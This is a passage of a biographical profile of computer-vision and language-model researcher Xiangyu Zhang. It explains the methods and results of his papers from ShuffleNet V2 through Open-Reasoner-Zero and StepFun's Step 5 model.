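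At its largest standard size, ShuffleNet V2 had a top-1 error of 25.1%, compared with 26.3% for the original ShuffleNet, and ran 63% faster on the graphics chip. It was only about 5% faster on the phone chip, so the main gain on phones was accuracy. Google reported an error of 25.3% for its MobileNet V2, almost the same as ShuffleNet V2, but Zhang and his co-authors got 26.7% when they trained it themselves. ShuffleNet V2 was 58% faster than MobileNet V2 on the graphics chip and 24% faster on the phone chip.

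### Single Path One-Shot

By 2018 the group was trying to automate network design. Zhang told an interviewer that 70% of people working in AI were still doing repetitive work that machines could take over. Architecture search, in which a program chooses a network's design, was one way to reduce that work. Its simplest form trains every candidate from scratch, which requires far too much computation on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

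A method that needs less computation trains one "supernet" containing all the candidates, then tests each candidate with the weights it inherits. But if all the parts train together, they come to depend on one another, and a candidate's inherited weights may not work well without the rest. In *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed most of this dependence by training one candidate at a time. Zhang was the second of seven authors and shared equal credit with Zichao Guo.

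Their supernet has 20 positions, each with four possible building blocks based on ShuffleNet V2, so it contains 4²⁰ designs, or about 1.1 trillion. At each training step, the program picks one block at random for each position and updates only the weights along that path. Over many steps, all the blocks receive roughly equal training in many combinations.

The search then works like breeding. The program starts with 50 designs, measures their accuracy using the supernet's weights and keeps the ten best. It makes new designs by combining pairs of these or randomly changing some of their blocks, and discards any that exceed a set limit on computation. After 20 rounds it has tested about 1,000 designs, and the researchers train the winner from scratch. For another phone with a different speed limit, a company can reuse the supernet and run only the search again.

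The best design found this way had a top-1 accuracy of 74.3%. Designs picked at random from the same supernet averaged about 73.7%, so the search added only around 0.6 percentage points. Most of the accuracy came from the building blocks, which people had designed. Searching over the number of channels as well raised accuracy to 74.7%. When Guo and colleagues gave their method the same design choices as two leading rivals, ProxylessNAS and FBNet, it was 0.1 to 0.3 points more accurate at equal computation.

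The full process took 29 GPU-days, including less than one for the search, compared with 31 and 36 for two rival methods. On a public benchmark of 15,625 designs, the supernet's ranking correlated only moderately with the true ranking (about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the method finds good designs but can't guarantee the best one.

### Contests and honours, 2017 to 2019

The profile lists the 2017 and 2018 COCO contests among Zhang's wins, along with the 2015 victories with ResNet. Asia Growth Partners describes Megvii's 2019 COCO win as its third in a row, which supports the claim that the company won in 2017 and 2018 but doesn't show what Zhang contributed to either win.

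The profile also lists two honours from 2019. Forbes China put him on its list of outstanding people under 30, and on 16 April the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence named him as the youngest of nine candidates in the first group of its young scientist programme. His candidacy doesn't show that he was selected. The academy helped fund the Single Path One-Shot paper and the group's later work on RepVGG and RepLKNet, which would fit with his selection, but the money could have come through a co-author.

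In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, over its alleged involvement in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision.

### RepVGG

ResNet's shortcuts make a network easier to train but less efficient to run, because the chip must keep a block's input in memory until the addition, and the addition itself takes time. A plain stack of 3×3 layers, like VGG, runs very efficiently but trains badly. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined the advantages of both by training a network with shortcuts and then removing them without changing its output. The first author, Xiaohan Ding, was a Tsinghua researcher interning at Megvii, and Zhang was the second of six authors.

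During training, each block sends its input down three branches: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and a direct copy. Each branch ends in batch normalization, and the block adds the results before applying ReLU. After training, simple algebra turns the three branches into one 3×3 convolution.

The merge is exact because everything before ReLU is linear, apart from adding constants. Once training is over, batch normalization uses a fixed mean μ, spread σ, scale γ and shift β for each channel. For a filter W,

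γ · (W∗x − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ · W)∗x + (β − γμ/σ),

where ∗ stands for convolution. The right-hand side is just another convolution with rescaled weights and an added constant. A 1×1 filter is the same as a 3×3 filter with zeros around its centre. A direct copy is a 1×1 filter with weight 1 for its own channel and 0 for all the others. All three branches therefore become 3×3 filters acting on the same input, and

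W₁∗x + W₂∗x + W₃∗x = (W₁ + W₂ + W₃)∗x.

For example, with one channel and no normalization, suppose the 3×3 filter has 0.5 at its centre and the 1×1 filter has weight 0.2. The merged filter has 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7 at its centre, and its other eight weights stay the same. Putting a ReLU inside the branches raised accuracy from 75.14% to 75.69% in one test, but it makes the merge impossible.

Although the merged network is equivalent to the branched one, training it directly gives worse results. A 28-layer RepVGG reached a top-1 accuracy of 75.14% when trained with all three branches, compared with 72.39% without the two extra ones. Adding only the copy branch produced most of the gain, raising accuracy to 74.79%. Merging the branches raised the speed from 1,061 to 1,817 images per second.

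One version of RepVGG matched ResNet-50's accuracy, at 76.5% against 76.3%, and ran 83% faster on the same graphics chip. The largest version exceeded 80%, which Ding and colleagues believed no plain network had done before. But it had 111 million weights, and they recommended MobileNet and ShuffleNet for low-power devices. The method also does little for networks that already have shortcuts. Putting RepVGG blocks into ResNet-50 improved its accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

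### RepLKNet

By 2022 Transformers were overtaking convolutional networks in image recognition. Transformers use patches of the image as tokens, so attention can combine information from distant parts of it. A 3×3 filter covers only a pixel and its immediate neighbours, so convolutional networks had relied on many layers to spread information across the image.

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether much larger filters could close the gap. Zhang is second of six authors on the preprint and is listed as project leader and corresponding author, the clearest statement of his role in any of these five papers. dblp lists only four authors for the conference version, with Zhang again second.

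They started from a theoretical estimate of the effective receptive field, the area of the image that noticeably affects one output. The field's width is proportional to K√L, where K is the filter's width and L is the number of layers. Doubling the field's width therefore takes either filters twice as wide or four times as many layers. By this formula, matching one layer of 31×31 filters would take about 107 layers of 3×3 filters.

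A 31×31 filter has 961 weights, compared with 9 in a 3×3 filter. The researchers avoided most of the extra computation by using depthwise filters, which read one channel each. Enlarging the filters from 3×3 to sizes between 13×13 and 31×31 increased the network's computation by only 18.6%. Standard software ran such large filters slowly, so the researchers wrote their own code, which was up to about 20 times faster in their tests.

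Large filters also needed two of Zhang's earlier ideas, the shortcuts from ResNet and the merged filters from RepVGG. In tests on MobileNet V2, 13×13 filters raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5% when the network had shortcuts, but lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0% when it didn't. The researchers also trained a small filter beside each large one and merged them afterwards, so that the network could still learn fine detail.

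The resulting network, RepLKNet, scored 84.8% on ImageNet and ran 43% faster than Swin-B, a Transformer of similar size that scored 84.5%. For naming the object in a photograph, 13×13 filters did almost as well as the largest, 31×31. Larger filters helped more with outlining objects, where going from 3×3 to the largest raised the score on a standard test from 46.1 to 49.2.

The measured receptive fields agreed with the theory. In ResNet-152, pixels in the middle 34% of the image accounted for 99% of the influence on the central output. In RepLKNet, the same share of influence was spread over 98.6% of the image.

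With more training data, the Transformer moved ahead. After pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, the bigger Swin model reached 87.3% and the bigger RepLKNet 86.6%. Ding and colleagues didn't know whether the gap came from poor tuning or a basic weakness of convolutional networks. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) later recommended small filters for any layers added to deepen a large-filter network, because nine blocks with 13×13 filters already covered enough of the image.

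### The group after Sun's death

Sun died in June 2022. The order of authors on Zhang's papers suggests that he then took over much of Sun's role as senior researcher. Of Zhang's 14 conference papers from 2022 on dblp, Sun is the last author on seven and Zhang on one. Of the 16 from 2023, Zhang is last on eight and Sun on one. The June 2022 preprint of PETRv2, a system for locating objects in three dimensions from several cameras, lists Sun last, while the 2023 conference version lists Zhang last.

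The research subjects also changed, though this had begun while Sun was alive. The first PETR paper, from March 2022, dealt with the kind of multi-camera vision that self-driving cars use, and several papers on driving followed. From July 2023, Zhang also co-authored papers on models that combined images with language, including ChatSpot, DreamLLM and Vary.

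## Chief scientist at StepFun, to December 2026

Jiang Daxin founded StepFun (阶跃星辰) in Shanghai in April 2023, after more than 16 years at Microsoft Research Asia, according to The Wire China. Much of StepFun's core algorithm team came from Megvii. Yin Qi, a Megvii co-founder, helped plan the company from the start and became its chairman in January 2026 (Tech Buzz China, *YIN Qi (印奇)*, 2026). StepFun is preparing to list in Hong Kong. TechNode reported in August 2026 that StepFun was moving its phone business into a separate company, though StepFun had not confirmed the plan (*StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses*).

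### The move from Megvii

Zhang probably started at StepFun in the second half of 2023. That August, Xi'an Jiaotong University still described him as head of Megvii's base-model group. An engineer who joined StepFun that December recalled a friend telling him that the company had graphics chips and that Zhang was there. His recollection appears in Huxiu's history of the company, *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年* (2026), which calls Zhang the most important figure on the algorithm side and says his reputation from ResNet attracted engineers.

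A paper from December 2024 still lists him under both Megvii and StepFun, but one from March 2025 lists him under StepFun alone. dblp still gives Megvii as his employer, which is probably out of date. He was chief scientist by December 2026, when a newspaper used the title, but it is unclear when he was appointed.

StepFun product manager Bai Huancheng (白宦成) listed a CVPR best paper award and the Future Science Prize among the team's honours in a September 2025 talk, *如何引入多模态大模型，丰富你的产品体验*. Zhang won both for ResNet.

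### Multi-matrix Factorization Attention

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. In an attention layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers calculated from the list that represents the token. The layer multiplies the new token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. A standard layer has many "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

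The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them instead of recalculating them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users. In long conversations, reading it from memory becomes the main limit on speed.

*Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to shrink the cache by giving all the heads in a layer one shared key and one shared value. Zhang is sixth of the eight authors. The first two, Jingcheng Hu and Houyi Li, share equal credit, and Hu worked on the paper as an intern at StepFun.

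An earlier design, multi-query attention (2019), also shares keys and values, but it loses accuracy. Hu and his co-authors argued that earlier designs had neglected the number and size of the heads. They used more heads and made each one larger. The cache holds only the shared key and value, so adding heads doesn't enlarge it, but making them larger does, because the key and value become longer.

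Extra heads do add weights, however. Suppose each token's list has H numbers and the shared key has C. A separate query matrix for every head would need H × C weights per head. The new design splits the calculation in two:

query for head h = x · S · Qₕ.

All the heads share the matrix S, which compresses the token's list x from H numbers to C. Each head then applies its own C × C matrix Qₕ. With H = 2,048 and C = 256, each head needs 65,536 weights of its own instead of 524,288.

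The saving in the cache follows from the same two numbers. A standard layer stores H numbers for the keys and H for the values of each token, and the new one stores C of each. In a 20-layer test model with H = 2,048, at two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes

2 × 2,048 × 20 × 2 = 163,840 bytes

with standard attention, and

2 × 256 × 20 × 2 = 20,480 bytes

with the new design, an eighth as much.

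In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. The cache shrank by 87.5%, from 196,600 bytes per token to 24,600. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the length they trained on, that is about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 3.2. Average accuracy over twelve benchmarks was 49.9%, compared with 49.0% for standard attention. The new design scored higher on eleven of the twelve and tied on the other.

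A second version, MFA-Key-Reuse, halves the cache again by storing only the key and calculating the value from it. Getting this to work took several attempts on the 20-layer model. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Each row from the third onward builds on the setup in the row above.

| Design | Cache per token | Perplexity |
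|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 163K bytes | 6.41 |
| Shared key and value | 20K bytes | 6.35 |
| Key also serves as value | 10K bytes | 6.55 |
| Extra matrix to turn key into value | 10K bytes | 7.88 |
| Residual connection around that matrix | 10K bytes | 6.65 |
| Learned gate on the matrix, starting at zero | 10K bytes | 6.45 |

The extra matrix made training unstable. The final version starts with the value equal to the key and learns a correction to it, much as a ResNet block learns a correction to its input. In the 7-billion-parameter test, it cut the cache to 6.25% of the standard size and lowered average accuracy by one percentage point.

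Hu and his colleagues also reported that their design outperformed multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for the same problem, while using a smaller cache. They trained the DeepSeek version themselves and found it very sensitive to its starting weights, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with standard attention. They did not test the design on larger models or measure how much the smaller cache speeds up a complete system, although Zhang's work on ShuffleNet V2 had shown how much theoretical savings can differ from actual speed.

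### Open-Reasoner-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In a sample OpenAI published, the model has to break a cipher, given one coded phrase and its solution, "Think step by step". It miscounts the letters in the solution as 18 instead of 15, then starts to list them one by one. A chain of thought lets a model work through a problem in stages and correct its mistakes, but every extra token takes time and computation.

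OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and a related model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned only to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Lin Junyang, who had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote in 钛媒体's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失* (2026) that R1 proved other laboratories could reproduce this kind of training and scale it up.

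DeepSeek had described the R1-Zero training only briefly. In March 2025, Hu, Yinmin Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a version of it in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, with the code, data, settings and weights. Xiangyu Zhang is the fifth of six authors, after Jiang Daxin, and the paper doesn't list each author's contribution.

They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and collected about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. They left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can't mark reliably. At each training step, the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 problems. An answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded the correct format, but Hu and his co-authors found that the model learned the format quickly without that reward. They thought a more complicated reward would only give the model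 more ways to earn points without solving the problem.

The training then has to decide how much credit each token deserves. Hu and his colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method from 2017, which trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far. With their settings, the credit for a token comes to

A = R − V,

where R is the final reward and V is the second network's prediction just before the token. If V is 0.3, the token gets 0.7 when the answer turns out right and −0.3 when it turns out wrong. The training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

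The formula is this simple because they set two parameters, γ and λ, to 1. Lower values are more common. With λ = 0.95, the effect of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token of distance, so a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of it. This is a serious problem when a chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens. In their tests, the average reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.8 with λ = 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated with λ = 0.95.

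They also dropped the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, training remained stable, benchmark scores were higher and each step took less computation.

The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 1,100 steps on the full set, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. DeepSeek had run its own version of R1-Zero training on the same Qwen base model, which allows a direct comparison. The table also includes QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model of the same size. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

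| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | not reported | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 33.5 | 90.6 | 54.5 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Hu and his co-authors called their results superior to DeepSeek's, but it is safer to say that the results matched DeepSeek's, because the margins were a third of a problem on AIME 2024, three problems on MATH500 and about one question on GPQA Diamond.

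Their more striking claim is that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but the amount of work in a step can vary. Each of their steps used 8,192 answers, for a total of almost 10 million, and the paper compares steps rather than answers or computing time. The result therefore shows that a simple, public recipe works, but not that it needs only a tenth of the computation.

Training on mathematics and reasoning also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55.1 for the base model to 74.4, above the 69.2 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Much smaller models gained less. The model with half a billion parameters reached 31.0 on MATH500 but only 1.0 on AIME 2024.

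Answers became longer during training, sometimes in sudden jumps. Around step 680 of one run, reward, answer length, and the length of correct answers containing words such as "wait" and "recheck" all started to rise faster. The researchers read samples from before and after that point and found more obvious reflection in the later ones, but they couldn't explain the change.

The six authors concluded from these results that the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training matter more than clever design. Their data experiment supports the claim about data, since training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH set soon stopped helping, while a set of 57,000 kept improving the model. By July 2026 *Ring-Zero* (2026) had applied this kind of training to a model with a trillion parameters, about thirty times the size of the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model.

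### Step 5

Long chains of thought had become a nuisance by late 2026. A reviewer in 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026) complained of flagship models that reasoned for tens of minutes as costs rose. Another, in 钛媒体's *实测阶跃STEP-5*, joked that models were now competing to talk less.

StepFun released Step 5, a model mainly for programming and other professional agent tasks, on 1 December 2026. It has about 600 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for any one token. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 40 points on its Intelligence Index, up from 29 for the earlier Step 5 Preview. That was the highest score among tested models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. According to IT之家's *阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰模型 Step 5* (2026), Step 5 generated 53% fewer tokens per task than the Preview on a weighted average, and the cost per task fell by 36%.

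Zhang discussed the design of Step 5 with students and staff at Tsinghua University, in a conversation that StepFun published on 7 December. National Business Daily's *反思“窄而深”* (2026) reported his remarks. He spoke of what "we" had considered in the design, so he evidently took part in it, though his individual contribution is unclear.

He described the architecture as "narrow and deep" (窄而深). A model's width is how many numbers represent each token, and its depth is how many layers it has. In a standard Transformer, the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so a model half as wide can have about four times as many layers with the same total number of weights.

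The aim was token efficiency, which means solving a task equally well with fewer tokens. A model can carry out only as many successive steps per token as it has layers. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. A deeper network could in theory do more of this reasoning internally and write a shorter chain of thought.

Zhang acknowledged that StepFun had established little of this. He said much of Step 5's token efficiency came from good post-training data, which is used in the later stages of training to teach a model how to reason and respond. He added that there was no clear causal evidence that greater depth had made the model more efficient, and that depth alone had not really solved multi-step reasoning.

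The release figures support his claim about training. StepFun said that Step 5 kept the Preview's architecture, so the 53% drop in tokens must have come from changes in training rather than a difference in depth. The figures don't separate the effect of post-training data from that of StepFun's other changes, or show whether a wider, shallower Step 5 would have needed more tokens. To test the effect of depth, StepFun would have to train a deep model and a shallow one of equal size on the same data, then compare how many tokens they use at the same accuracy.

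Zhang said that if he were designing the next model, he might consider a loop with intermediate supervision. A looped network passes its numbers through the same layers several times, so four passes through 20 layers give 80 layers of computation with only 20 layers' worth of weights. But a network trained only on its final output may not learn to use the extra passes, a problem similar to the one that led to ResNet. Zhang therefore suggested gradually increasing the depth of computation during training and adding intermediate training signals, so that the model uses the extra depth.

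Other companies were already working on looped models. 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) linked the surge of interest in them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had released a looped model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Zhang's proposal differs from a plain loop mainly because it emphasizes supervising the intermediate steps.

He also called code one way of representing the physical world. StepFun has a practical interest in this idea because it is developing agents that control robots by writing code, and in December it was advertising for robotics researchers. But Zhang did not want to believe that code was the final representation. He said people obviously don't understand the world by coding, and he believed there must be a more fundamental representation that is also easier to learn.
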